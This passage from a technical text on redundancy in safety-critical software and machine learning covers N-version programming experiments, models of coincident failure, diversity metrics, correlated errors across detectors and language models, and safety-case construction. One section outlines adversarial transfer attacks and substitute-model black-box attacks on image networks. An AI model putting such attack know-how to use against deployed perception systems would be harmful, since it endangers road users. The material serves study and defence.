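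Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing. The UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not reported whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Counting identical faults is not enough, because faults that look unrelated, in different parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. Conversely, the cosine mistake was in four programs but made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

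The reply is convincing on the main point because others have repeated the result. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, used a development process close to UCLA's. It tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that their failures were not independent.

It is less clear how far the result applies to professional teams working on large systems. These experiments relied on students, and the programs in Knight and Leveson's averaged 554 lines. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. They noted that a participant with more than ten years' professional experience made mistakes whose effects overlapped with those of a student who had none, but that is a single case.

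*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Coding agents built on models from several companies received the original specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This was a smaller improvement than in 1986, although more than two thirds of the groups never failed.

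Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when the same model had written all three. Using different models therefore helps but does not make failures independent.

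### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their developers share nothing except the task. They imagine all the programs that teams might write for it. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on x, so it measures how difficult x is. The argument has four steps:

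- A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p = E[θ], the average difficulty.
- On one particular input x, two separately developed programs both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
- On a randomly chosen input, they both fail with the average of this probability, E[θ²].
- The variance of θ is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

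If failures were independent, the probability that two programs both fail would be p² alone. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Whenever some inputs are harder than others, programs from this population therefore fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

The effect can be large. Suppose that θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Then:

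p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
p² = 10⁻⁶
E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴

The pair fails 100 times as often as independence predicts. If the first program has failed, the input must be one of the difficult 1%, so the second program has a 10% chance of failing instead of 0.1%. If θ were 0.001 on every input, each program would have the same average failure rate, but the pair would fail on only one input in a million. A low failure rate for each program is therefore not evidence that the programs fail independently.

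Knight and Leveson's data fit this account. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, so if failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on about 0.5 inputs per million (p²). Their counts imply that the average pair failed together on about 13 per million.

The same reasoning applies to two neural networks if some images, such as those of a distant person in dark clothing, are hard for most networks. Even if two teams collected data and trained their networks in complete isolation, both networks could miss that person.

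Developers cannot use the formula to calculate the reliability of a particular product. To estimate θ(x), they would need many separately developed versions, but a real project has two or three. The formula also gives an average over all possible pairs, whereas a particular pair may never fail together, or may fail on exactly the same inputs. Developers would have to measure how often their own pair fails together, but at very low failure rates, joint failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for ultra-reliable software.

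### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both programs come from the same population. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They considered what happens when a manager requires the teams to work differently, for example with different programming languages or test methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the probability of a joint failure is

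P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. If the covariance is negative, the pair is more reliable than it would be if the two methods failed independently.

Suppose each of two methods fails with probability 0.1 on its own difficult 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. The probability that both fail on the same input depends on how much the two difficult sets overlap.

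| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | Joint failures per million inputs | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | positive |
| 50% | 50 | positive |
| 1% | 1 | zero |
| 0% | 0 | negative |

In this example, independence requires an overlap of exactly 1%. Even half the maximum overlap gives 50 times as many joint failures.

Negative covariance is possible, but nobody has a good reason to assume it in a real project. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues consider that experiment rather contrived.

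Using a different method for the second program can also make joint failures more common. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult for method A, which fails on them with probability 0.1, and that method B fails with probability 0.2 on those inputs and 0.5 on some others. The two methods have very different weaknesses, but a program made with A and one made with B fail together on at least 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 of inputs, or 200 per million, compared with 100 per million for two programs made with A.

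Keeping teams apart can also do harm. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340, although certification did not rely on it. Both manufacturers used different types of processor in the redundant computers.

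### Two-out-of-three voting

Developers also have to decide how to combine the channels. For the pedestrian detector, each arrangement trades missed pedestrians against ghost braking.

| The car brakes if a pedestrian is reported by | It misses a pedestrian if | It brakes for nobody if |
|---|---|---|
| either of two detectors | both miss | either raises a false alarm |
| both of two detectors | either misses | both raise a false alarm |
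| at least two of three detectors | at least two miss | at least two raise a false alarm |

Two-out-of-three voting is attractive because a single faulty detector can cause neither error. If each detector fails independently with probability p, the system fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.001, this is about 3 in a million. In the example with a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs, the true figure is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³:

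0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 0.00028

That is 280 failures per million, fewer than the 1,000 of a single detector but more than 90 times the number calculated by assuming independence.

Common causes have a similar effect on hardware. Littlewood gives the example of a two-out-of-three system that must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If failures were independent, each component could fail on up to 1.8% of demands and the system would still meet this target. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit for each component falls to about 0.5%.

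Adding more versions helps less than it would if failures were independent. In an example with assumed difficulties, Eckhardt and Lee considered versions that each failed on two in 10,000 inputs on average. They needed 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent. On inputs where more than half of all possible versions fail, voting makes failure more likely. If θ(x) is 0.6, a majority of three versions fails with probability 0.648, and the probability approaches 1 as more versions are added.

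A voter also needs outputs it can compare. In an earlier study of the launch task, programs that did the same calculation in a different order gave slightly different numbers, which looked like failures. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers.

The outputs of object detectors are harder to compare. One detector may draw a single box around a woman and her bicycle, while another draws a box around each. The voter then needs a rule to decide which boxes refer to the same object. Two correct detectors will seem to disagree if the rule is too strict, and the voter may treat two pedestrians as one if the rule is too loose.

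Requiring programs to produce comparable outputs can reduce their diversity. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms. The programs also had to produce the same intermediate results in a set order so that the voter could check them. Knight and Leveson argue that these requirements made the designs practically identical.

With yes-or-no outputs, any two detectors that are wrong also agree, so the voter accepts their answer. Wrong answers may differ when the outputs are values such as distances, which can leave the voter without a majority. Mark Joseph, one of the UCLA critics, argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only when the errors match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no output when it needs to.

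When redundant programs disagree, the consequences depend on whether the system has a safe response. In the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, two programs ran on different processors, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. The crew could still land using backup procedures. A railway system near Gothenburg turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. A car has no equally simple option when its detectors disagree, since driving on can kill a pedestrian and sudden braking can cause a crash.

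### Different sensors and conventional fallbacks

Training a second network on the same camera images can provide model diversity, but both networks depend on the camera. Functional diversity goes further by using channels with different inputs or working principles. For example, aircraft carry instruments that use different physical principles to estimate speed or altitude.

| Type of redundancy | Example | Failure it can cover | Failure it may not cover |
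|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware redundancy | The same network on two computers | One computer breaks down | The network misses a person |
| Model diversity | Two different networks using one camera | One network misses a person whom the other finds | Glare hides the person from the camera |
| Functional diversity | A camera with a network, and a radar with a conventional program | Glare hides the person from the camera | Both channels follow the same mistaken requirement |

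A system with two kinds of sensor is not necessarily redundant. In SMIRK, the radar has to detect an object before the network classifies it, so the car fails to brake if either misses the person. To serve as a backup, the radar would need to be able to trigger the brakes without the network, for example through a simple program that brakes for any solid object in the car's path.

Engineers can also specify such a program, review its code and test it with established methods. But it may brake for objects that a car could safely drive over, so its designers have to limit what counts as an obstacle.

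Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming that functionally diverse channels fail independently. Different sensors reduce the chance that one physical problem disables both channels, but the designers of their processing may still find the same situations difficult. Claims that joint failures are rare therefore need evidence. For example, if the designers of SMIRK's detector and of a radar fallback all considered only upright pedestrians, the fallback might ignore anything close to the ground, and neither channel would stop the car for a person who had fallen in the road.

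The channels can also share a later component. In the Tempe crash, adding another kind of sensor to feed the same tracking software would not have helped, because the software would still have discarded the woman's earlier positions.

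## Whether separately trained models fail on different inputs

Joint failures of well-tested programs are too rare to count, but image detectors fail more often. SMIRK's requirements, for example, allow its detector to miss 7% of nearby pedestrians. A developer can therefore measure how much two detectors' failures overlap by running both on the same labelled images and recording which pedestrians each one misses.

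### Measuring the overlap

Suppose that detectors A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 pedestrians:

| | B finds the pedestrian | B misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| A finds the pedestrian | 860 | 40 |
| A misses the pedestrian | 40 | 60 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten ways to measure diversity. Three of them work as follows for this table:

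- Disagreement is the share of cases that exactly one model gets right: (40 + 40)/1,000 = 8%.
- The double-fault rate is the share that both get wrong: 60/1,000 = 6%.
- The Q statistic is (860 × 60 − 40 × 40)/(860 × 60 + 40 × 40) ≈ 0.94. It is 0 if the failures are independent, 1 if all of one model's failures are also failures of the other, and −1 if the models never fail together.

If the failures were independent, the two detectors would miss about 10 of the same pedestrians instead of 60. For a car that brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian, the double-fault rate matters most, because it is the share of pedestrians for whom the car does not brake.

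Counting how often two models are both right or both wrong is a poor measure of overlap. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two models that are each right 95% of the time agree in this sense on 90.5% of cases even if their errors are independent. Error consistency, written κ, corrects for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula:

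κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Models A and B each detect 90% of pedestrians, and they agree on 92% of them. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so Cohen's κ is 0.10/0.18 ≈ 0.56.

This correction can mislead when one model is much better than the other. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that κ is forced towards 0 as one model's accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose that detector A misses 10% of pedestrians and detector B misses 1%, all of whom A misses too. Then κ is only 0.17, which suggests that the detectors fail on largely different inputs, but A would not detect any of the pedestrians that B misses. Q is 1 in this case, which correctly shows the overlap.

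Small test sets add uncertainty. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for published comparisons between image classifiers and people. The intervals were so wide that each model's interval overlapped those of the models ranked next to it.

### When more disagreement brings no safety

Now compare A and B with another pair, C and D, which each miss 200 of the same 1,000 pedestrians.

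| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by each detector | 100 | 200 |
| Disagreement | 8% | 24% |
| Q statistic | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Error consistency | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Missed by both detectors | 60 | 80 |

C and D look more diverse when measured by disagreement, Q and error consistency, but a car that uses them fails to brake for more people. They disagree more mainly because they make more mistakes.

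A majority vote of three equally accurate models can be less accurate than each model alone, even when they tend to fail on different inputs. Kuncheva and Whitaker examined every possible group of three classifiers that each get 18 of 30 objects right. In one group, the average Q was −0.16, so the classifiers failed together less often than independence predicts, but their majority vote was right on only 17 objects. Of their 54 correct votes, 13 were outvoted because the other two classifiers were wrong, and 7 were surplus because all three were right.

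The three were never all wrong about the same object. If their task were to detect pedestrians and the car braked whenever any of them reported one, together they would miss no one, though the car might brake for many false alarms. So the value of diversity also depends on how the system combines the outputs.

Kuncheva and Whitaker trained 14,700 groups of three classifiers to recognise breast cancer from measurements of cell images. None of the diversity measures had a rank correlation above 0.47 with a group's improvement over its best member, which they considered too weak to be useful. Shipp and Kuncheva found that only the double-fault rate and a measure of difficulty tracked the accuracy of majority voting reasonably well. The measure of difficulty is the variance from Eckhardt and Lee's formula, calculated for the particular models being combined. The result did not surprise them,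 because both measures depend partly on how accurate the models are.

### The ambiguity decomposition

For models that estimate a number, there is an exact relation between diversity and accuracy. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published it in 1995 as the ambiguity decomposition. If the system averages the models' estimates, then

squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − ambiguity

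The ambiguity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose that a pedestrian is 20 metres away and two models estimate the distance:

| Estimates | Average | Models' average squared error | Ambiguity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m and 24 m | 21 m | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 22 m and 28 m | 25 m | 34 | 9 | 25 |

The ambiguity is never negative, so the averaged estimate's error is never larger than the models' average error. But it can be larger than the best model's error. In the second row, the averaged estimate is 5 metres off and the better model is only 2 metres off. Both rows have the same ambiguity because it depends on how far apart the estimates are, not on the true value. The formula does not apply to votes on yes-or-no answers, as Kuncheva and Whitaker's trio shows.

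### What makes two networks differ

Image classifiers with different designs have often failed on the same images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The average model was wrong on 24.4% of images. For two models with that error rate and average similarity, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 69% of the time. Some of these shared errors may come from mislabelled images, on which any model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

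Most of those models had learned from the same labelled photographs. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tested whether different training would make more of a difference. They paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with others and measured disagreement. For the main comparison they used only models with 74 to 78% accuracy, which avoids the confusion between diversity and inaccuracy in the example of C and D. Disagreement rose in this order:

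| What differs between the networks | Example |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | The same network trained twice |
| Training settings | A different learning rate |
| Architecture | A convolutional network and a transformer |
| Training objective | Predicting labels, or matching altered copies of the same photograph |
| Training data | Labelled photographs, or images with captions from the web |

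ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of images correctly, and ALIGN, a network trained on captioned images, classified 75.5% correctly. Combining the two raised accuracy to 83.4%. CLIP, also trained on captioned images, did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects but worse on nature. Networks with different architectures trained on the same data did not differ by category in this way.

The effects in the last two rows of the table are hard to separate, because the networks that differed most usually had both a different objective and different data. The order of the rows still matters to a manufacturer that buys detectors from two suppliers. If both suppliers trained on the same public driving datasets, different architectures may provide less diversity than the manufacturer would expect from the design documents.

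### Several detectors in a driving simulator

Since 2019, Fumio Machida has studied N-version machine learning, which applies N-version programming to trained models. In early work, Machida counted the inputs that at least one model gets right and the inputs that all models get right. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) extended these counts to individual objects, because one image may contain several objects. No voting method can correct an error that every detector makes, so the share of such errors limits how much redundancy can help.

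They tested seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, shared errors on about 7% of objects, counting false detections as well as misses. Pairs of YOLO versions shared errors on about 15%. But SSD and YOLOv5n, which also have different architectures, shared the most errors, at nearly 16%. SSD was the least accurate of the five detectors whose scores they reported individually, while FCOS was among the best. These percentages therefore reflect the detectors' accuracy as well as their diversity.

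Using more detectors did not reliably improve the output either. The best single detector had an average precision of 0.588. Four detectors reached 0.609 when the system kept objects that at least half of them reported, but five reached only 0.559. At least one of the five was right about nearly 96% of objects, so a correct answer was usually available, but the voting rule failed to select it.

### Cameras and laser scanners

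A different sensor should provide more diversity than a different network, although Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did not include sensors in their ranking. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same scenes. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. The figures below are percentages of 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The last column is the product of the two detectors' miss rates.

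| Objects | Both find | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 29.4 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 12.1 |
| All, within 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| All, 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| All, 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 26.6 |
| All, beyond 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 47.9 |

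The second sensor helps a lot, since lidar found 36% of the pedestrians that the camera detector missed. For pedestrians κ is about 0.31, roughly half the value that Mania and colleagues' averages imply for image classifiers, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. But in every row, the two detectors missed more of the same objects than they would if their misses were independent. Distance is one shared difficulty, but it can't be the only one, because the excess also appears within each range of distances.

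The high miss rates may include detections that a car could still brake for, because a detection counted only if its box, seen from above, overlapped the true one by at least 30% of their combined area. For a person who takes up 70 centimetres of road, a box 40 centimetres too far away counts as a miss. A network that merges the raw signals might detect an object that neither sensor reveals alone, which two separate channels cannot do.

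Sensors can also become less reliable together at long range. In *CLOCs-R* (2026), which combines camera, lidar and radar, 97% of real cars within 30 metres had a confident and well-placed camera detection, compared with 8% at 100 to 200 metres. Radar hardly helped at that range, because it returned a signal for 62% of the real cars that the lidar detector reported but also for 39% of the lidar detector's false detections.

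Different sensors can share faults unrelated to the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay the data before the system combines it, as well as calibration faults. If the record of where a sensor points is wrong, the system puts that sensor's detections in the wrong place, even though every sensor appears to work normally.

### Attacks that work on several networks

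Networks can fail together more often under attack than measurements on ordinary images suggest, because an attacker looks for inputs that make them fail. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a small change designed to fool one image classifier often fooled others, including some trained on different images, an effect researchers call transfer. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues later showed that attackers can fool a network without access to its internals. They train a substitute on the network's answers, then use images that fool the substitute to attack the original.

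An attack designed for one network can transfer to another because it exploits patterns that the first network relies on, and separately trained networks often rely on similar patterns. An attacker who knows both networks in a car can search directly for a single change that fools both. Changing only the camera image does not affect the radar signal, so an independent radar channel protects better against this kind of attack than a second camera network does.

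### Better models and more similar mistakes

The largest studies of overlapping errors concern language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

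This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same input, which matters for voting because two models that make the same mistake outvote a correct third.

Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Models from the same developer often share training data, which may explain part of this. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first leaderboard. There, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than two average models. The effect remained for models from different companies.

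Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 language models, using a version of κ that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain the trend. Using a different architecture did not seem enough to avoid it. They do not settle the cause. One possibility is that the leading developers train on much the same public text.

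A pair of better models can be safer even if their failures overlap more. If A and B improved until each missed 50 pedestrians, 45 of them the same, their overlap would rise from 60% to 90%, but the car would fail to brake for 45 people instead of 60. The second detector would add less, though, because it would detect only 5 of the people the first had missed, instead of 40.

Shared mistakes also make one model less useful for checking another. Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers, and each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. In the same way, if one detector labels the test images for another, the test can miss mistakes that both make.

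### Training models to be different

The simplest way to try to make networks diverse is to train each one on a different part of the data, but each then learns from fewer examples. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite an experiment in which a group of networks trained on random subsets was no more accurate than one network trained on all the data.

Boosting trains models in sequence and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. It works badly if those examples are mislabelled or the pedestrian in them isn't visible, because the later models then learn from noise.

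Another approach adds a reward for diversity to the loss. In negative correlation learning, each model's loss is its squared error minus a multiple of its squared difference from the group's average. If the multiple is 1 and the true distance is 20 metres, two models that estimate 10 and 30 metres both have a loss of zero. Their average is correct, but each model is 10 metres off, so neither could serve as a backup if the other broke down. A smaller multiple makes each model more accurate but the group less diverse.

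The conflict between making models differ and keeping them accurate is sharper for yes-or-no answers, because disagreeing with a correct answer is always an error. If model A is wrong on 10% of images and training forces model B to disagree with A on 20%, B must be wrong on at least 10%. Useful training would make B disagree only where A is wrong, but B would then have to be right on the images that were hard for A. Goel and colleagues call making models less similar without harming their abilities a challenging open problem.

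### Whether internal features predict joint failure

Rare joint failures take a lot of data to observe, so it would be useful to predict them from the networks themselves. Researchers can compare the outputs of hidden layers, assuming that networks that use similar features make similar mistakes.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) supports this assumption to some extent. The method fits a simple classifier to each network's internal outputs and compares the classifiers' scores image by image. Networks with similar scores also had a high κ, but both measures come from the same fitted classifiers, so we should expect some relation between them. The comparison also needs test images, so it cannot reveal shared failures on kinds of images that nobody collected.

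Networks that use different features can still fail on the same inputs. One network may recognise people by their outlines and another by the texture of their clothes, but both will miss a person in a dark coat if the camera records only black pixels. Two networks with nearly the same features can also give different answers to a borderline image. A developer can therefore treat high internal similarity as a warning that two networks are too alike, but low similarity is weak evidence that they will fail on different inputs.

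### Disagreement as a warning

The strongest argument for using several models is that they are often more accurate together and that their disagreement can reveal a doubtful input. Even weaker models can help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues raised one network's accuracy from 82.9% to 86.7% by adding only models that were each at most 77.4% accurate.

Disagreement, however, warns of an error only when at least one model is right. In the example of A and B, disagreement flags 40 of the 100 pedestrians whom A misses. For the other 60, both detectors report an empty road and the system appears certain. Further warnings can be lost depending on how developers combine the models. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), four networks together estimate how uncertain each lidar detection is, but every detection starts from a box drawn by the first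 network. If that network misses a car, the system raises no warning even when the other three have found it.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends using diverse training sets and development tools, and measuring failure correlations where possible. An overall correlation can still obscure the conditions in which models fail together most often. In Cao and colleagues' data, both detectors missed 31% of all objects, but 82% of distant pedestrians who reflected only a few laser pulses. A developer who relies on two channels needs the double-fault rate for each such condition, with enough examples to measure it.

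## Putting the four kinds of evidence into one safety argument

Suppose a developer has a written requirement, some proofs from a solver, a set of test results and a measurement of how often a camera detector and a backup channel miss the same pedestrian. A safety argument has to connect all four to the claim that, within its operational design domain, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian no more often than its safety target allows.

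Burton and Herd express such a claim as a formula in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. For an input x and a network M, A(x) means that x fits the assumptions about the domain, and G(x, M(x)) means that the output meets the requirement. The system is acceptably safe if

P(G(x, M(x)) is true, given that A(x) is true) ≥ the accepted level

This probability depends on how often each input occurs in service, which nobody knows exactly. The developer therefore has to infer the claim from premises that the evidence can support. For the pedestrian detector, they are:

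1. The requirement captures the hazard.
2. The network meets the requirement wherever a proof exists.
3. Tests on representative data limit the failure rate everywhere else.
4. A diverse second channel catches most of the remaining failures.

### Objections and replies

Experts can leave a danger out of the requirement, as SMIRK's experts did with people who are not upright. Burton and Herd trace this problem to an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian. They suggest a simpler requirement to detect every obstacle, human or not, which covers a person lying in the road even if nobody thought of that case. But this makes ghost braking more likely, so the developer needs another requirement to limit it. Burton and Herd also suggest narrowing the operational design domain, which leaves experts less to overlook. Both changes make the first premise easier to believe, but they also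 make the system less useful.

The second premise adds little to the argument for the detector, because each proof covers only slight changes to one image. In the premise's defence, a proof completely rules out one cause of failure near that image, such as faint sensor noise, and no number of tests can do that. But it hardly changes the overall failure rate. If proofs of correct behaviour cover a share c of the demands in service, and the network fails on a share q of the others, then

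failure rate = (1 − c) × q

For the detector, c is practically zero, so the failure rate would be the same without the second premise.

The third premise therefore has to support most of the claim, and it holds only as far as the tests match conditions in service. Burton and Herd point out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as an automated car, so every measured failure rate is an approximation. A developer can reduce this problem by testing each condition separately. If the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians in every listed condition, it misses at most 1% across those conditions, however often each one occurs. Showing this takes about 300 failure-free trials per condition. The 1% limit will be pessimistic if the difficult conditions are rare, and it does not apply to conditions missing from the list.

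The second channel may not catch "most" failures, because the same inputs tend to be difficult for both channels. In the driving data that Cao and colleagues analysed, lidar found only 36% of the pedestrians that the camera detector had missed. For objects of all kinds, the share was 54% at 10 to 30 metres and 72% within 10 metres. But a car travelling at 70 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop, so a detection within 10 metres comes too late to prevent the crash.

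These figures may understate the benefit of a second channel, because a car gets several chances to detect the same person as it approaches. A developer would have to measure joint failures over whole encounters to find out.

### How the premises depend on one another

Each kind of evidence needs something from the others.

| Evidence | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Proof from a solver | A requirement from experts, and well-chosen images around which to check robustness |
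| Failure rate from tests | A requirement that defines a failure, and a list of conditions from experts |
| Overlap between two channels | Representative data on which to count joint failures |
| Requirement | Test results and service records that reveal missing cases |

One oversight can therefore weaken the whole argument. If nobody thinks of people who have fallen in the road, the requirement omits them and the solver proves nothing about them. The test data probably contain none, so the developer also measures the overlap between the channels without them. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure if it happened in a set of pumps. An assessor who treats the four kinds of evidence as independent repeats the assumption that Knight and Leveson found to be false for their 27 programs.

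The links can also help developers find mistakes. A counterexample from a solver may show that a rule was too strict, and a disagreement between two channels in service may reveal a kind of pedestrian missing from the data.

### Why testing cannot show that joint failures are extremely rare

Suppose that two detectors each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10⁸ demands. The developer cannot assume independence, so the alternative is to test the pair. By the 3/p rule, this takes

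3 ÷ 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ failure-free trials

Testing with 100 cars, each facing one demand per day, would take about 8,200 years. Testing a single detector for a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, or 300 days at the same rate.

The developer might hope to save time by studying only the first detector's failures. The second detector would have to fail on no more than one in 10,000 of them. To show this, the developer needs 30,000 failures of the first detector, with the second one right every time. Since the first detector fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting them takes

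30,000 × 10,000 = 3 × 10⁸ demands

which is the same number as before. Staging difficult scenes would be quicker, but the developer would then have to show that the staged failures resemble those in service.

Weaker claims need much less testing. The following table assumes that the pair never fails during the test.

| Share of the first detector's misses that the second finds | Failure rate of the pair | Demands needed | Time for 100 cars |
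|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years |
| 99% | 1 in a million | 3 million | 82 years |
| 99.99% | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 8,200 years |

A fleet the size of Waymo's (4,488 cars), with the same number of demands per car, would need 67 days for the first row and 183 years for the last. A developer can therefore hope to show that a second channel makes the system ten or perhaps a hundred times as reliable, but not ten thousand times.

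### The same argument for ACAS Xu

The argument goes further for ACAS Xu, mainly because proofs can cover much more of what the network does. Experts can write its requirements as ranges of numbers, and the old lookup tables provide a reference for the correct advice. The tables may contain bad advice, but engineers can look for it by simulating encounters with the tables alone, which they would have to do even without a network.

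Solvers can then check whole ranges of inputs, but they have found counterexamples to some of the standard properties, so either those networks need repair or the rules need review. In the formula (1 − c) × q, the share c of demands covered by proofs can now be large. If c were 99%, the overall failure rate would be a hundredth of q, the failure rate on the remaining demands. A property that holds for every input in a range does so however often each input occurs, so the argument depends less on representative data.

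The tables are also finite, so a developer can run the network on every entry instead of a sample, and store the correct advice wherever the network gets it wrong. Checking inputs between the entries would still require a solver. Werner and colleagues explain that networks alone cannot compress the tables without losing information. They describe a hybrid design called Safety Net, which saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct.

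The fourth premise is weaker than it may seem. The tables would make a poor second channel, because the network learned from them and will tend to repeat their mistakes, and because the network and the tables would rely on the same measurements of the other aircraft's position. Even a network that always matches the tables does not guarantee that two aircraft stay apart.

Burton and Herd cite an earlier project that resembles ACAS Xu in this respect. The project's developers built a convincing argument for a simple learned function because they could determine the relevant properties of both the model and its environment with high certainty.

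### Recording the argument

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram so that a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the main claim is at the top, followed by the strategy for supporting it, then smaller claims, and finally the evidence. Boxes at the side contain the context and assumptions. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) is a similar notation.

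Burton and Herd use GSN for a general argument about a learned component. Their strategy is to identify the ways the component can fall short, then show that developers have reduced each weakness or limited its effects. Five other claims support the main claim, and each of the four kinds of evidence can support at least one of those five.

| Claim | Evidence for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
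| The safety requirements are complete and consistent | Expert knowledge, known dangerous conditions |
| The data are sufficient for training and testing | Checks on representativeness and labels |
| The design suits the task and limits the effect of known weaknesses | A diverse second channel, plausibility checks |
| The trained network performs well enough | Proofs and tests |
| The operator can deal with new problems in service | Monitoring, and procedures for restricting or stopping use |

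Developers can build such a diagram by following AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It covers the life cycle from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and includes patterns for linking the evidence from each stage to the safety goals. Developers repeat the stages as they learn more, and consider the network's safety only as part of the whole system.

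Borg and colleagues used AMLAS for SMIRK. Zeller and Schnitzer say it is unclear whether the resulting argument, though large, is complete. They also consider AMLAS generic because it does not start from the particular weaknesses of learned components.

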